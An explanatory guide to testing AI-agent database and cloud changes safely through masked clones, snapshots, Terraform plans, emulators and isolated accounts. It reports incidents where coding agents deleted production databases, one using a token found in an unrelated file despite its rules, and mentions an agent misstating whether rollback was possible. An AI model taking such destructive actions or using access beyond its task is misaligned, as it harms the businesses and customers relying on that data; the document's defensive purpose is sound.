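It should also compare the size of the largest group and the number of entries of each shape. The shape of `RD6 2QT`, for example, is two letters, a digit, a space, a digit and two letters. If production has 212 entries of an odd shape and the masked parent has none, the masking program has removed that shape from the data.

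Some differences between the masked and real data will remain, so the finished script should be run once more on an unmasked clone, without the agent. A trusted program can run it and report only the time taken, the number of rows changed and any error code. It must withhold the full error message, which may contain a customer's row. If the run fails, a staff member can look at the row and describe the problem to the agent without the personal details.

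### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about a person who is or could be identified. The EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* distinguishes two kinds of masking. Pseudonymisation makes data harder to link to a person but doesn't aim to cut the link completely. Anonymisation makes the data unlinkable to anyone, so the GDPR no longer applies. Replacing Ruth's email address with a keyed code is pseudonymisation, because the shop can recompute the code from her address and match it to her.

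The EU Court of Justice has ruled on a test database much like the shop's. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 81*, an ethical hacker broke into the copy in September 2019. Digi hadn't deleted it after the repair, and was fined 100 million forints (about €280,000), according to GALA's *To Copy, or Not To Copy, That Is the Question*. In October 2022 the court accepted that testing and correcting errors was compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data. But the court also said that processing that is lawful at first may become unlawful over time, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The expiry date on a clone therefore helps with legal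 compliance as well as saving disk space.

A later case, EDPS v SRB, concerned data that had been pseudonymised. The SRB, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people concerned that it would. CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press release of 4 September 2025, sets out three findings:

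1. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.
2. Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. It may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people.
3. The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at that time. What Deloitte could do made no difference to it.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the shop cannot treat keyed codes as anonymous when it sends them to a model provider in the usual arrangement, although the second finding might suggest that it can. In the guidelines' example, an online retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the data is personal for both. A model provider that handles the shop's queries only on the shop's instructions would be in the agency's position.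 A recipient that uses the data for its own purposes is judged by its own ability to identify the customers, but the shop would then need a legal basis for giving it the data.

Under the draft, a whole dataset counts as personal if even one person in it is identifiable and the shop doesn't handle that person's data separately. The draft also states that a contract forbidding re-identification isn't enough by itself, that masking is a use of personal data and needs a legal basis, and that companies shouldn't call data "anonymous" when people are still identifiable. The shop still has the originals and could match most masked rows to them by order number, so it should assume that the GDPR applies to its masked clones. Masking is still worthwhile for security, because a leak would reveal much less.

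Some of these rules are not yet final. Consultation on the anonymisation guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB also adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) describes them as ongoing work as of February 2026.

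The GDPR may change through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to revise the definition of personal data, and the EU's data protection supervisor said the change would "significantly narrow" it. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that on October 21, 2026 member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. An explanatory paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a proposed Article 29a that would move existing guidance on identifiability into the binding text and have the EDPB specify when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations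 will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

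## Copying machines and cloud services

Besides changing the shop's database, the agent edits the checkout code so that new orders get a region, restarts the checkout program, and raises the disk size in the Terraform file from 2 TB to 3 TB. If an attempt fails and the agent resets only the database clone, the edited code still refers to a `delivery_region` column that no longer exists.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent's Python program has read the database's structure into memory and holds an open connection. Resetting only the database leaves the program with out-of-date information about the tables. Copying only the program means both copies write to the same database, so each attempt picks up the other's changes.

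A full test therefore needs snapshots of both the database and the machine where the agent works. Cloud settings need other methods, because providers don't offer a copy-on-write clone of an account's servers, networks and permissions.

### Saving files, memory and terminals

Files are the easiest part to copy, because copy-on-write storage works for any file. Some tools, such as *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), store even less by recording only the changes in the agent's workspace folder. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system that gives each attempt its own view of a folder. However, a link to a path outside the folder still leads to the original file, so an agent that edits the file through the link changes it for every attempt.

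*Fork, Explore, Commit* argues that copying files is enough for most current agents, because they save their progress in files. This works for the shop's code and migration script, but a half-finished fill is also a running program, and its memory may hold the only record of which batch comes next.

CRIU, a Linux tool, can save a running program along with everything the program has started. *TClone* (2026), a system for agents that use a desktop, does the same job in these steps:

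1. It briefly freezes the programs.
2. It records which program started which, their threads and open files, and the exact point each has reached.
3. It lets the originals resume once this record matches a snapshot of the files, and writes the memory to disk in the background.
4. It recreates each program in a new container under its old process number, so that programs that refer to each other by number still work.

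Snapshots take longer when they include memory as well as files. In preliminary tests by Ang and colleagues, their tool Checkpoint-lite saved files alone in 66 milliseconds, whatever their size. It took 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB of files and memory, while CRIU with Podman, a program that runs containers, took 8.84 seconds.

Later snapshots can save only the parts of memory that a program has changed, which Linux marks. After a restore, however, every part counts as changed, so CRIU has to save everything again. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by clearing the marks just before the restored programs resume. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of the program ready in memory and writes it to disk while the agent waits for the model, which cuts the time for saving and restoring to milliseconds.

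It is easy to forget to save the terminal session. Columbia's DAPLab points out that an agent's commands often depend on the current folder, variables set earlier and background jobs. Suppose the shop's agent sets a variable to the address of its clone, and a restore brings back the files but not the variable. If the migration script then uses a default address from a settings file, it could connect to the wrong database. The lab's tool, Waypoint, saves the terminal session along with the files and running programs.

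A snapshot of a whole virtual machine can include all of this, but it also includes the operating system and is usually larger. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that disk snapshots on Amazon's EC2 servers took more than 30 minutes. *Blockdiff* (Alberti, 2025) describes the replacement, which stores only the blocks that differ from a base disk. It creates a 20 GB snapshot in about 200 milliseconds, and the snapshot can then be copied to storage at about 2 GB a second. Cognition had earlier used the ZFS file system inside the machine, but only for the user's home folder, so it couldn't undo installing a software package. Blockdiff saves only disks, and Alberti listed efficient memory snapshots as an open question.

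| Method | Files | Running programs | Terminal session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Workspace folder only | No | No |
| Saved Docker image | Yes | No | No |
| Podman with CRIU | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Waypoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual machine, disk only | Yes | No | No |
| Virtual machine, disk and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Descriptions of commercial products don't always agree. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that snapshots at E2B, a hosted sandbox service, leave out live memory, but Guo and colleagues list E2B among the systems that save running programs. Users can check whether any product saves live memory by starting a program that counts seconds, taking a snapshot, restoring it and seeing whether the program is still counting.

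### Tests of rollback

DAPLab also released StateFork, a common set of commands for running, saving and restoring an agent's environment. It works with Docker, Podman, virtual machines and Waypoint, and the lab used it to test the same agent on several of them with the TerminalBench tasks.

The lab first ran the agent 20 times from a clean start and kept the best attempt, which solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. It then let the agent search from saved states. With Docker, which saves only files, the search did about as well as the 20 fresh attempts. With Podman and CRIU, it did worse. With Waypoint, it matched the result of the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and then exceeded it.

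The lab blames Podman's result on slow checkpoints and on the missing terminal session, but the test doesn't separate the two causes. The lab was also comparing its own product with alternatives, and its post doesn't name the model or give the final success rates.

The AgentRewind experiments better isolate the effect of an incomplete restore. Before each model decision, AgentRewind saves the workspace and the agent's context (the text the model reads). When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point, writes a note about what went wrong, and continues from there with the note in its context.

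Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After each submission, the agent learns only which requirement it failed first. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers also continued each of 50 stuck runs both ways. Carrying on from the current state rescued 8% of them, and rewinding rescued 30%.

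They then switched off parts of the system:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not rewound | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not rewound | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all. It leaves the agent with a history that doesn't match the files. The shop would create the same mismatch if it restarted its agent with no history on a half-migrated clone and didn't tell it that the migration was partly done.

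MettleBench probably overstates how much the method helps. Many of its tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo, such as dropping a column, which is where rewinding helps most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers wrote, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts did worse than either, at 70.8%.

### Effects outside the machine

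AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and Waypoint's snapshots also cover only the machine itself. Suppose the fill program runs on the agent's machine and its database clone is on another. The agent takes a snapshot of its machine after batch 40, lets the program continue to batch 60 and restores the snapshot. The program's memory is back at batch 40, but the database has committed 20 more batches and has probably closed the connection that the restored program will try to use.

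If the program reconnects and repeats those batches, the shop's fill still gives the right result because it computes the same regions again. But a program that adds ten loyalty points to each customer's balance would add them twice if it repeated a batch.

The remedy is to save the agent's machine and the outside service together. Planarian, a system by Guo and colleagues, waits until no command is running, then freezes the machine, saves it and records the service's state before letting the machine continue. If the service offers clones, as Neon and Dolt do, Planarian can use them.

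For other services, Planarian records how to reverse each call. When the agent updates some orders, for example, Planarian saves the old rows, runs the update and records which rows changed, all in one transaction. To roll back, it restores the old values in reverse order. The prototype can do this only for SQL databases. It rejects any call that it doesn't know how to reverse, such as a request to send emails.

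This method is safe only if nobody else changes the same data, as on a private clone. On production, a customer might correct an address after the agent's update, and writing the old row back would erase the correction. Saving old rows also takes space, at least 80 GB for all the shop's orders, so resetting a clone is better where one exists.

Guo and colleagues measured a 1–3% increase in completion time on system and database administration tasks. Their headline result, an improvement of up to 15 times, is for scores in a Mario game, so it doesn't show how much rollback helps an agent that manages databases.

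### What a Terraform plan compares

Changes to the cloud account need a substitute for a clone. The three below run from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Substitute | What it creates | What the shop learns about its disk change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Nothing | Whether Terraform would alter, replace or delete the server |
| Emulator | Entries in a local program | Whether the emulator accepts the requests |
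| Separate account | Real servers and disks | Whether the provider accepts the change, and how long it takes |

Terraform produces a plan as follows:

1. It reads the state file, which links each name in the code to a real resource. The name `aws_db_instance.main`, for example, might refer to the shop's production database server.
2. It asks the provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file.
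3. It compares the answers with the code.
4. It lists the differences. If a resource is in the code but not in the state file, Terraform plans to create it. If it is in the state file but not in the code, Terraform plans to destroy it.

When only a setting differs, Terraform changes the resource in place if it can and otherwise replaces it. The plan for the shop's disk should show one resource to change, with the size going from 2,000 to 3,000 GB. If the plan shows a replacement instead, the agent should stop. Terraform marks the setting responsible with "forces replacement".

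Renaming is a common trap. Suppose the agent tidies the code and changes `aws_db_instance.main` to `aws_db_instance.orders`. The server is the same, but the state file still lists it under the old name. Terraform finds an old name with no code and a new name with no server, so it plans to destroy one database and create another, empty one. The agent can prevent this by adding a `moved` block, which records that the old name and the new name refer to the same resource:

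`moved { from = aws_db_instance.main, to = aws_db_instance.orders }`

In a real file, the two settings go on separate lines without the comma. The new plan should then list a move, with nothing to create or destroy.

A plan also catches many obvious errors. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues ran a Terraform benchmark's reference solutions, which were supposed to be correct. 89% got through Terraform's set-up step, and only 59% produced a valid plan. The causes included faulty code and missing packages.

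But making a plan doesn't submit the change to the provider, which may still refuse it because the account has reached a limit, another customer has taken a name, or the agent's role lacks a permission. The plan also doesn't show how long the database would be slow or unavailable during the change. State files often contain passwords in plain text, so giving an agent the file may also give it access to production.

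### The DataTalks.Club deletion

If the state file is wrong, the plan is wrong too. DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how he lost its production database in February 2026:

1. Grigorev was moving the website of another project to AWS. He added it to the Terraform set-up that already managed the course platform, which saved perhaps $5–10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping the two apart.
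2. At about 10 p.m. on February 26 he began work on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview, he says that the plan contained about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, and it was already carrying out the plan.
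3. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only those, and it started doing so with AWS's command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the one that listed production. Grigorev didn't notice.
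5. The agent then wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it continue. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the production database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but it wouldn't have deleted production by itself. As long as the state file listed only the duplicates, `terraform destroy` would have removed only those. The command became dangerous when the file that correctly described production replaced that state file.

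Running `terraform plan -destroy` would have revealed the switch, because it lists what a destroy command would delete without deleting anything, and the list would have included the production database. Terraform normally shows the same list and waits for confirmation before destroying anything, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev then moved the state file to shared storage, so that every computer uses the same one, and put the new project in its own Terraform set-up. His agent no longer runs Terraform commands; he reads each plan and runs them himself. The shop can make plans easier to check by writing down beforehand how many resources should change. For the disk, that number is one, so a plan to create a hundred resources would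 stand out.

### How closely emulators match the cloud

When the agent asks for a database server, an emulator may only add a name and some settings to a list on the local machine. The agent can therefore try its Terraform code hundreds of times without creating anything real. Nekrasov and colleagues switched their benchmark from AWS to the emulator LocalStack for this reason, and also to avoid managing accounts and hitting AWS's request limits.

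An emulator can give the wrong answer. *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, a study presented in 2025 by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, measured how often this happens with LocalStack and Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of Azure storage. A program generated sequences of calls with varied values and sent each sequence to both the emulator and the real service. The researchers compared the answers, the error messages and the stored data, and traced each difference to its cause.

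| Emulator | Imitated service | Share of calls that differed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocalStack | DynamoDB, AWS's key-value database | 51% | 27 of 53 |
| Azurite | Blob, Azure's file storage | 43% | 31 of 72 |
| LocalStack | S3, AWS's file storage | 34% | 33 of 97 |
| Azurite | Queue, Azure's message queue | 11% | 2 of 18 |
| Azurite | Table, Azure's simple table storage | 7% | 1 of 15 |
| Both | All five services | 37% | 94 of 255 |

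The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 differing calls as supported. A call counts as different if even one set of values produces a different result, so 37% is not the chance that a given request gets a wrong answer.

Tests of real software give a better idea of the practical effect. Mazhar and colleagues took ten open-source projects with 893 tests that use these services. Of those tests, 100 (about 11%) gave different results on the emulator and in the cloud, and 79 of the 100 came from a single project. In 96 cases the test passed on the emulator and failed in the cloud, which is dangerous because testing on the emulator alone would miss the failure. The high share of such cases is partly a selection effect. Nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators, so their developers had probably already repaired or removed tests that wrongly failed there.

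Several of the differences matter for an agent that changes infrastructure:

- **Deletion:** Azure deletes a storage container in the background and refuses to create another with the same name until it has finished. Azurite deletes the container immediately. A script that replaces a container therefore works on Azurite and can fail on Azure.
- **Permissions:** The emulators often accepted requests that lacked the required authorisation, which accounted for 8% of the differences. Success on an emulator doesn't show that the agent's role has the rights it needs, or that the role blocks what it should.
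- **Recovery:** Azure and Azurite both report success when a user restores a deleted container. Azure brings back the contents, but Azurite creates an empty container.

The study covered storage and database services, but not the servers and networks that make up much of a typical Terraform set-up. It also left out speed. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which tested banking software on an emulator called Moto, notes that Moto doesn't imitate the delays of AWS's services or their limits on request rates. The shop can't use an emulator like this to find out how long its disk change would take.

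According to Quarkus, LocalStack has archived the free community edition of its emulator, and developer Hector Ventura has released a free alternative called Floci. The figures from 2025 don't apply to Floci, so before switching, a team should check whether Floci handles the team's calls the same way the real service does.

### Emulators written by language models

AWS has over 240 services, and people who write emulators by hand can't keep up. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the emulator Moto covered 236 of 731 calls, about 32%, across four AWS services. For Network Firewall, which filters traffic, Moto covered 5 of 45 calls, or 11%. It could create a firewall but not delete one. LocalStack didn't emulate that service. Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, gives the 11% as LocalStack's coverage,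 but the paper's table attributes it to Moto.

The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write an emulator from AWS's documentation. Their method limits what the model can write:

1. The model describes each type of resource as a list of properties and the calls that may change them. A public IP address, for example, has a location and may be attached to a network interface.
2. The descriptions may use only four operations, which read a value, write a value, check a condition and call another resource. A check can state that nobody may delete the address while it is attached.
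3. The researchers' checks look for impossible behaviour, such as a call that should only describe a resource but alters it.
4. A separate program runs the descriptions as an emulator.

The full design also compares the emulator with the real cloud and lets the model correct any differences, but the reported results do not include this step.

The generated emulator covered all 45 Network Firewall calls, and its answers matched those of AWS on 11 of 12 test sequences of calls. When the same model wrote emulator code directly, without the restrictions, the answers matched on 3. In one failure, the direct version reported success when asked to start a server that was already running, whereas AWS returns an error.

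Twelve sequences are too few to estimate an error rate. The faults the paper describes also concern virtual machines and networks, and it gives no separate accuracy figure for Network Firewall. The emulator has an answer for all 45 calls, but how often those answers are right is still unknown.

*MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to the services that an application calls. It uses a language model to generate many possible responses from a service's specification, including rare values, errors and timeouts. In tests on ten applications with 65,000 lines of code in total, it found 119 distinct server errors, at an average cost of less than $0.20 per service. The shop could use it to see what its checkout does when the email service stops responding. MockMaster wouldn't help with the disk, because it tests how a program reacts to a service, not what a change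 does to infrastructure.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking an imitation needs. The researchers built versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services for testing agents, then compared the imitations' responses with ones recorded from live accounts. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug in the imitations and 65 peculiarities of the real interfaces. Each imitation keeps its data in a small database, so the researchers can save an inbox before a test and restore it afterwards, a rollback that a live email account doesn't offer.

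### Building a copy in a separate account

The shop can find out for certain whether its cloud provider will accept a change only by trying it on the provider's real service. To do this safely, it can open a second AWS account, build a copy of its infrastructure there from the same Terraform files and let the agent enlarge the copied disk. If the agent's credentials work only in that account, a mistaken `terraform destroy` deletes only the copy.

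Grigorev told Rootly that he would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service. Because he works alone, he kept a single account to avoid the extra work. This is reasonable for a small course platform but riskier for a shop that takes orders all day.

The second account needs its own state file. If the agent used production's file with the test account's credentials, Terraform would look for the production servers in the test account, find none, and plan to create them all. If the agent carried out that plan, the shared file would list the test servers instead of the production ones, and the next person to work on production would start from the wrong list.

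**Quotas.** Providers limit how many servers, processors and addresses an account can have in each region. A new account often has lower limits than one in use for years, so the build may stop halfway for a reason unrelated to the change. The shop should ask for higher limits before the test. Testing in the production account would avoid this problem, but it is riskier because the test could use up capacity that production needs on a busy day.

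Calls to storage services are cheap. Mazhar and colleagues ran one project's 189 storage tests on Azure 500 times for $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. Servers and disks cost more because the provider charges for as long as they exist. If the database server costs $1 an hour and its 3 TB disk costs $360 a month, a two-day test costs about $72, and a copy that someone forgets to delete for a month costs $1,080.

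A smaller copy is enough for some questions. A server with a 20 GB disk can show whether Terraform replaces the server when the disk grows. To learn how long the real change takes and how much it slows the database, the shop needs a full-size disk and a realistic load.

**Start-up time.** An emulator starts in seconds, but a cloud database can take much longer. Grigorev now uses a program to build a fresh database from a backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. An agent that rebuilt everything after each failed attempt would spend most of its time waiting, so it should first correct its code using plans and an emulator.

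To bring in the data as well, the shop can share a snapshot of its masked database with the second account. If the snapshot is encrypted with AWS's default key, the second account can't open it, so the shop must first make a copy encrypted with a key that both accounts can use.

Some settings can't be the same in both accounts:

- The shop's web address can lead to only one of the two copies, so the test copy needs another address and its own security certificate.
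- Some names, such as those of most S3 storage areas, must be unique across all AWS customers. The test copy needs different names, and any program with the old name written into its code will fail or reach production's files.
- The payment provider may accept connections only from production's network addresses.
- AWS restricts new accounts to sending email to approved recipients until it has reviewed them.
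- Permission rules often contain the account's number. If the agent copies such a rule unchanged, it still refers to production's resources.
- Anything that staff set up by hand in the provider's web portal is missing from the Terraform files, and therefore from the copy.

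## Cutting the copy off from production

A copy built from production's files and settings keeps many of production's connections. Even with a masked clone and a separate AWS account, the shop's agent could still damage the real shop if a forgotten file in the copy held a working production password. In 2026, two agents destroyed live databases through connections like these. One used a token it found in a file, and the other put production's address in the wrong field of a command.

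### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database ran on Railway, a hosting company. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in staging. It was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
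2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume. That volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

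Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working on staging came to send the ID of a production volume. Crane's explicit safety rules for the agent didn't prevent the deletion.

The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were still paying through Stripe, a payment service, but had no account in the restored database.

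The agent deleted the volume on Friday, April 24, 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to April 25, and the post places the deletion on the previous afternoon. Crane also calls April 23 "the day before our incident". ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) instead gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday.

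### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway's version comes mainly from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Everything, like every Railway token | Everything in the account, but narrower tokens existed |
| What happened to the visible backups? | Railway deleted them with the volume | They only looked unavailable in the dashboard |
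| Were there other backups? | None that Crane could use, except one from three months earlier | Yes, off-site copies that Railway keeps for disasters |
| How fast was the recovery? | No answer after 30 hours | 30 minutes once the chief executive and Crane were in contact |

Abdelwahab describes four kinds of access. An account token works everywhere in a customer's account, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project or one environment, such as staging. The fourth kind, OAuth, lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside program. Crane was wrong that Railway couldn't limit a token to one environment, since a project token can be limited that way, and one limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the first three kinds differ only in where they work, so a customer apparently couldn't create an ordinary token that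 could change web domains but not delete disks. Abdelwahab also concedes that the set-up page didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted all its backups, and the dashboard no longer showed any. But Railway still had the data and restored it. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that the company keeps both user backups and disaster backups, but it is unclear from the published accounts which of them supplied the restored data. Crane later confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when he and Cooper got in touch, more than a day after the deletion.

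Before the incident, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, the API now waits 48 hours too. Railway also delays deleting the backups. These delays let customers recover their data, but the agent could still use its token to start the deletion.

### The agent's written confession

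After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane published the reply as a confession "in writing", and news reports repeated it.

The model generated a plausible reply from Crane's question, the project's rules and the commands it had already run, all of which were in its context. It had no separate record of its reasons to consult. Some parts of the reply can be checked, because the rules were in the project's files and Railway received the request, but the claim that the agent had "guessed" can't be checked this way. Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback was possible, and Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged what it said.

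Records made during the work are better evidence. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a team that found its production database empty, with no mass deletion in the application's logs and no faulty release. The team worked out what had happened from the database and the transcript of an agent's session. A transcript shows which commands the agent ran and what they returned, but it can't establish why the model chose them. The shop should store these transcripts where the agent can't edit them, and keep the cloud provider's request log as a check.

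### How Prisma uses a shadow database

The second deletion involved Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure from a program's code. To plan a new migration, Prisma first has to work out what structure the existing migrations produce. Older versions do this by running them all on a spare database, which Prisma calls the shadow database:

1. Prisma erases everything in the shadow database.
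2. It runs the migrations in the project's folder, from the oldest to the newest.
3. It compares the resulting tables with the structure that the developer wants.
4. It reports the differences, from which it can write the next migration.

The erasure is needed because leftover tables would make the migrations fail or distort the comparison. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. But Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that some hosts don't let a program create databases, so the user has to set one up and give Prisma its address. Prisma then erases whatever database is at that address, without asking for confirmation.

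### The Supabase deletion of July 2026

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to July 28 and quotes the developer's Reddit post. The developer decided to try Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and within ten minutes it had wiped the whole database. According to the post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 had worked on the same project without doing this.

The project was a personal website with pages that compare tools, and its live database was on Supabase. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to that database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov reports that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the live database's address to the `--shadow-database-url` option. Prisma erased the database and rebuilt it from an outdated migrations folder.

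All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Twenty were presumably recreated empty. The other two, which held blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The command is hard to recognise as dangerous because its name suggests a comparison and it contains no word such as "drop" or "reset". To see the risk, someone approving it would have had to know what a shadow database is and recognise the address as production's. A year earlier, Prisma (2025) had added a safety check that makes the tool ask for confirmation when it detects an agent running a destructive command. The announcement's example is `prisma migrate reset --force`, which is much easier to recognise as dangerous.

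Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. It instead compares two stored descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). Madden is promoting Prisma's own product, but this change removes the field that the agent filled in wrongly. Teams on older versions sometimes still need a spare database. Prisma's `create-db` command creates a temporary Postgres database with its own connection string and deletes the database after 72 hours by default. An agent that has only this connection string can't give Prisma production's address by mistake.

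A Railway customer had made the same error in May. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) doesn't say whether a person or an agent ran the command. It erased about nine months of a department's work records, and the customer may never have switched on scheduled backups. Less than two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, Railway replied that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". The new 48-hour delay for deleted volumes didn't help either, because Prisma had removed only the tables stored on the volume.

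### How a copy can reach production

Suppose the shop copies the machine that runs its checkout, along with the database. The copy could affect production in several ways.

The copied machine may contain a deployment token in a settings file and a database password in its shell history. Deleting those files may not cut off access to production, because a cloud machine can often request temporary credentials from its provider. If the copy starts with production's cloud role attached, it gets production's permissions even with no secrets on its disk.

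**Addresses.** Madden mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change one field. Its settings file contained production's address, and the database tool didn't check which database it was connected to. A database can contain addresses too. Postgres can show a table on another server as if it were local, and a clone copies that link along with any saved password. If the shop's database links to its warehouse's stock table this way, an `UPDATE` to that table on the clone changes the real stock figures.

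**Shared storage and identifiers.** The clone's invoice links lead to production's files in S3. If the agent tests a script that deletes old orders and their invoices, the script deletes the clone's copy of the orders but the real invoices. Sharing a Terraform set-up between two projects, as at DataTalks.Club, carries a similar risk.

A **queue** is a list of jobs waiting for a program to pick them up. Suppose four programs on production take new orders from a queue and send them to the warehouse. The copied machine starts a fifth program, which connects to the same queue and takes about one order in five. At 1,000 orders an hour, about 200 go to the copy and never reach the real warehouse. Customers would probably notice before the shop did, because nothing on production reports an error.

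**Scheduled jobs.** If the shop renews its customers' subscriptions at 2 a.m., a copy left running overnight may try to charge everyone a second time. Some schedules are stored in the database itself. The Postgres extension pg_cron, for example, keeps its jobs in a table, so a clone has the same jobs and can start running them as soon as its server boots.

**Emails, payments and webhooks.** A webhook is a message that one program sends to another over the web when something happens. Suppose the shop's database sends its courier a webhook whenever an order changes. The fill changes every order, so the clone would send the courier 10,000 messages a second for eleven hours. The clone may also contain 3,000 order confirmations that were waiting to be sent when the shop took the snapshot. If the clone sends them as well as production, the customers will receive them twice.

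Masking removes only some of these risks. Email to the masked addresses at example.com reaches nobody, because that domain is reserved for examples. But a randomly generated phone number may belong to a stranger, who would then receive a text about someone else's parcel.

### New credentials and replaced secrets

The shop should close these paths before the agent gets access, and most of them before the copied programs first start. A job can run within seconds of booting. The program that builds the copy should therefore begin with a network that has no route out and then do the following:

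1. Issue credentials that work only on the copy.
2. Replace the secrets that came with the copied files and data.
3. Open the network to a short list of test services.
4. Switch off scheduled jobs and queue programs.
5. Mark the copy so that other programs can recognise it.

For the first step, the build program can create a database account on the clone that doesn't exist on production:

`CREATE ROLE copy_agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...' VALID UNTIL '2026-12-12';`

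The password is random and stops working on the date given. A new account is better than a new password for an old one, because changing the checkout account's password on the clone doesn't change it on production, and the agent may find the old password in a file. The copied checkout program needs to log in, so the build program gives it a new password on the clone and blocks logins from all the other copied accounts. For the control plane, the agent gets a role in the separate AWS account or, on a host like Railway, a token for a single test environment.

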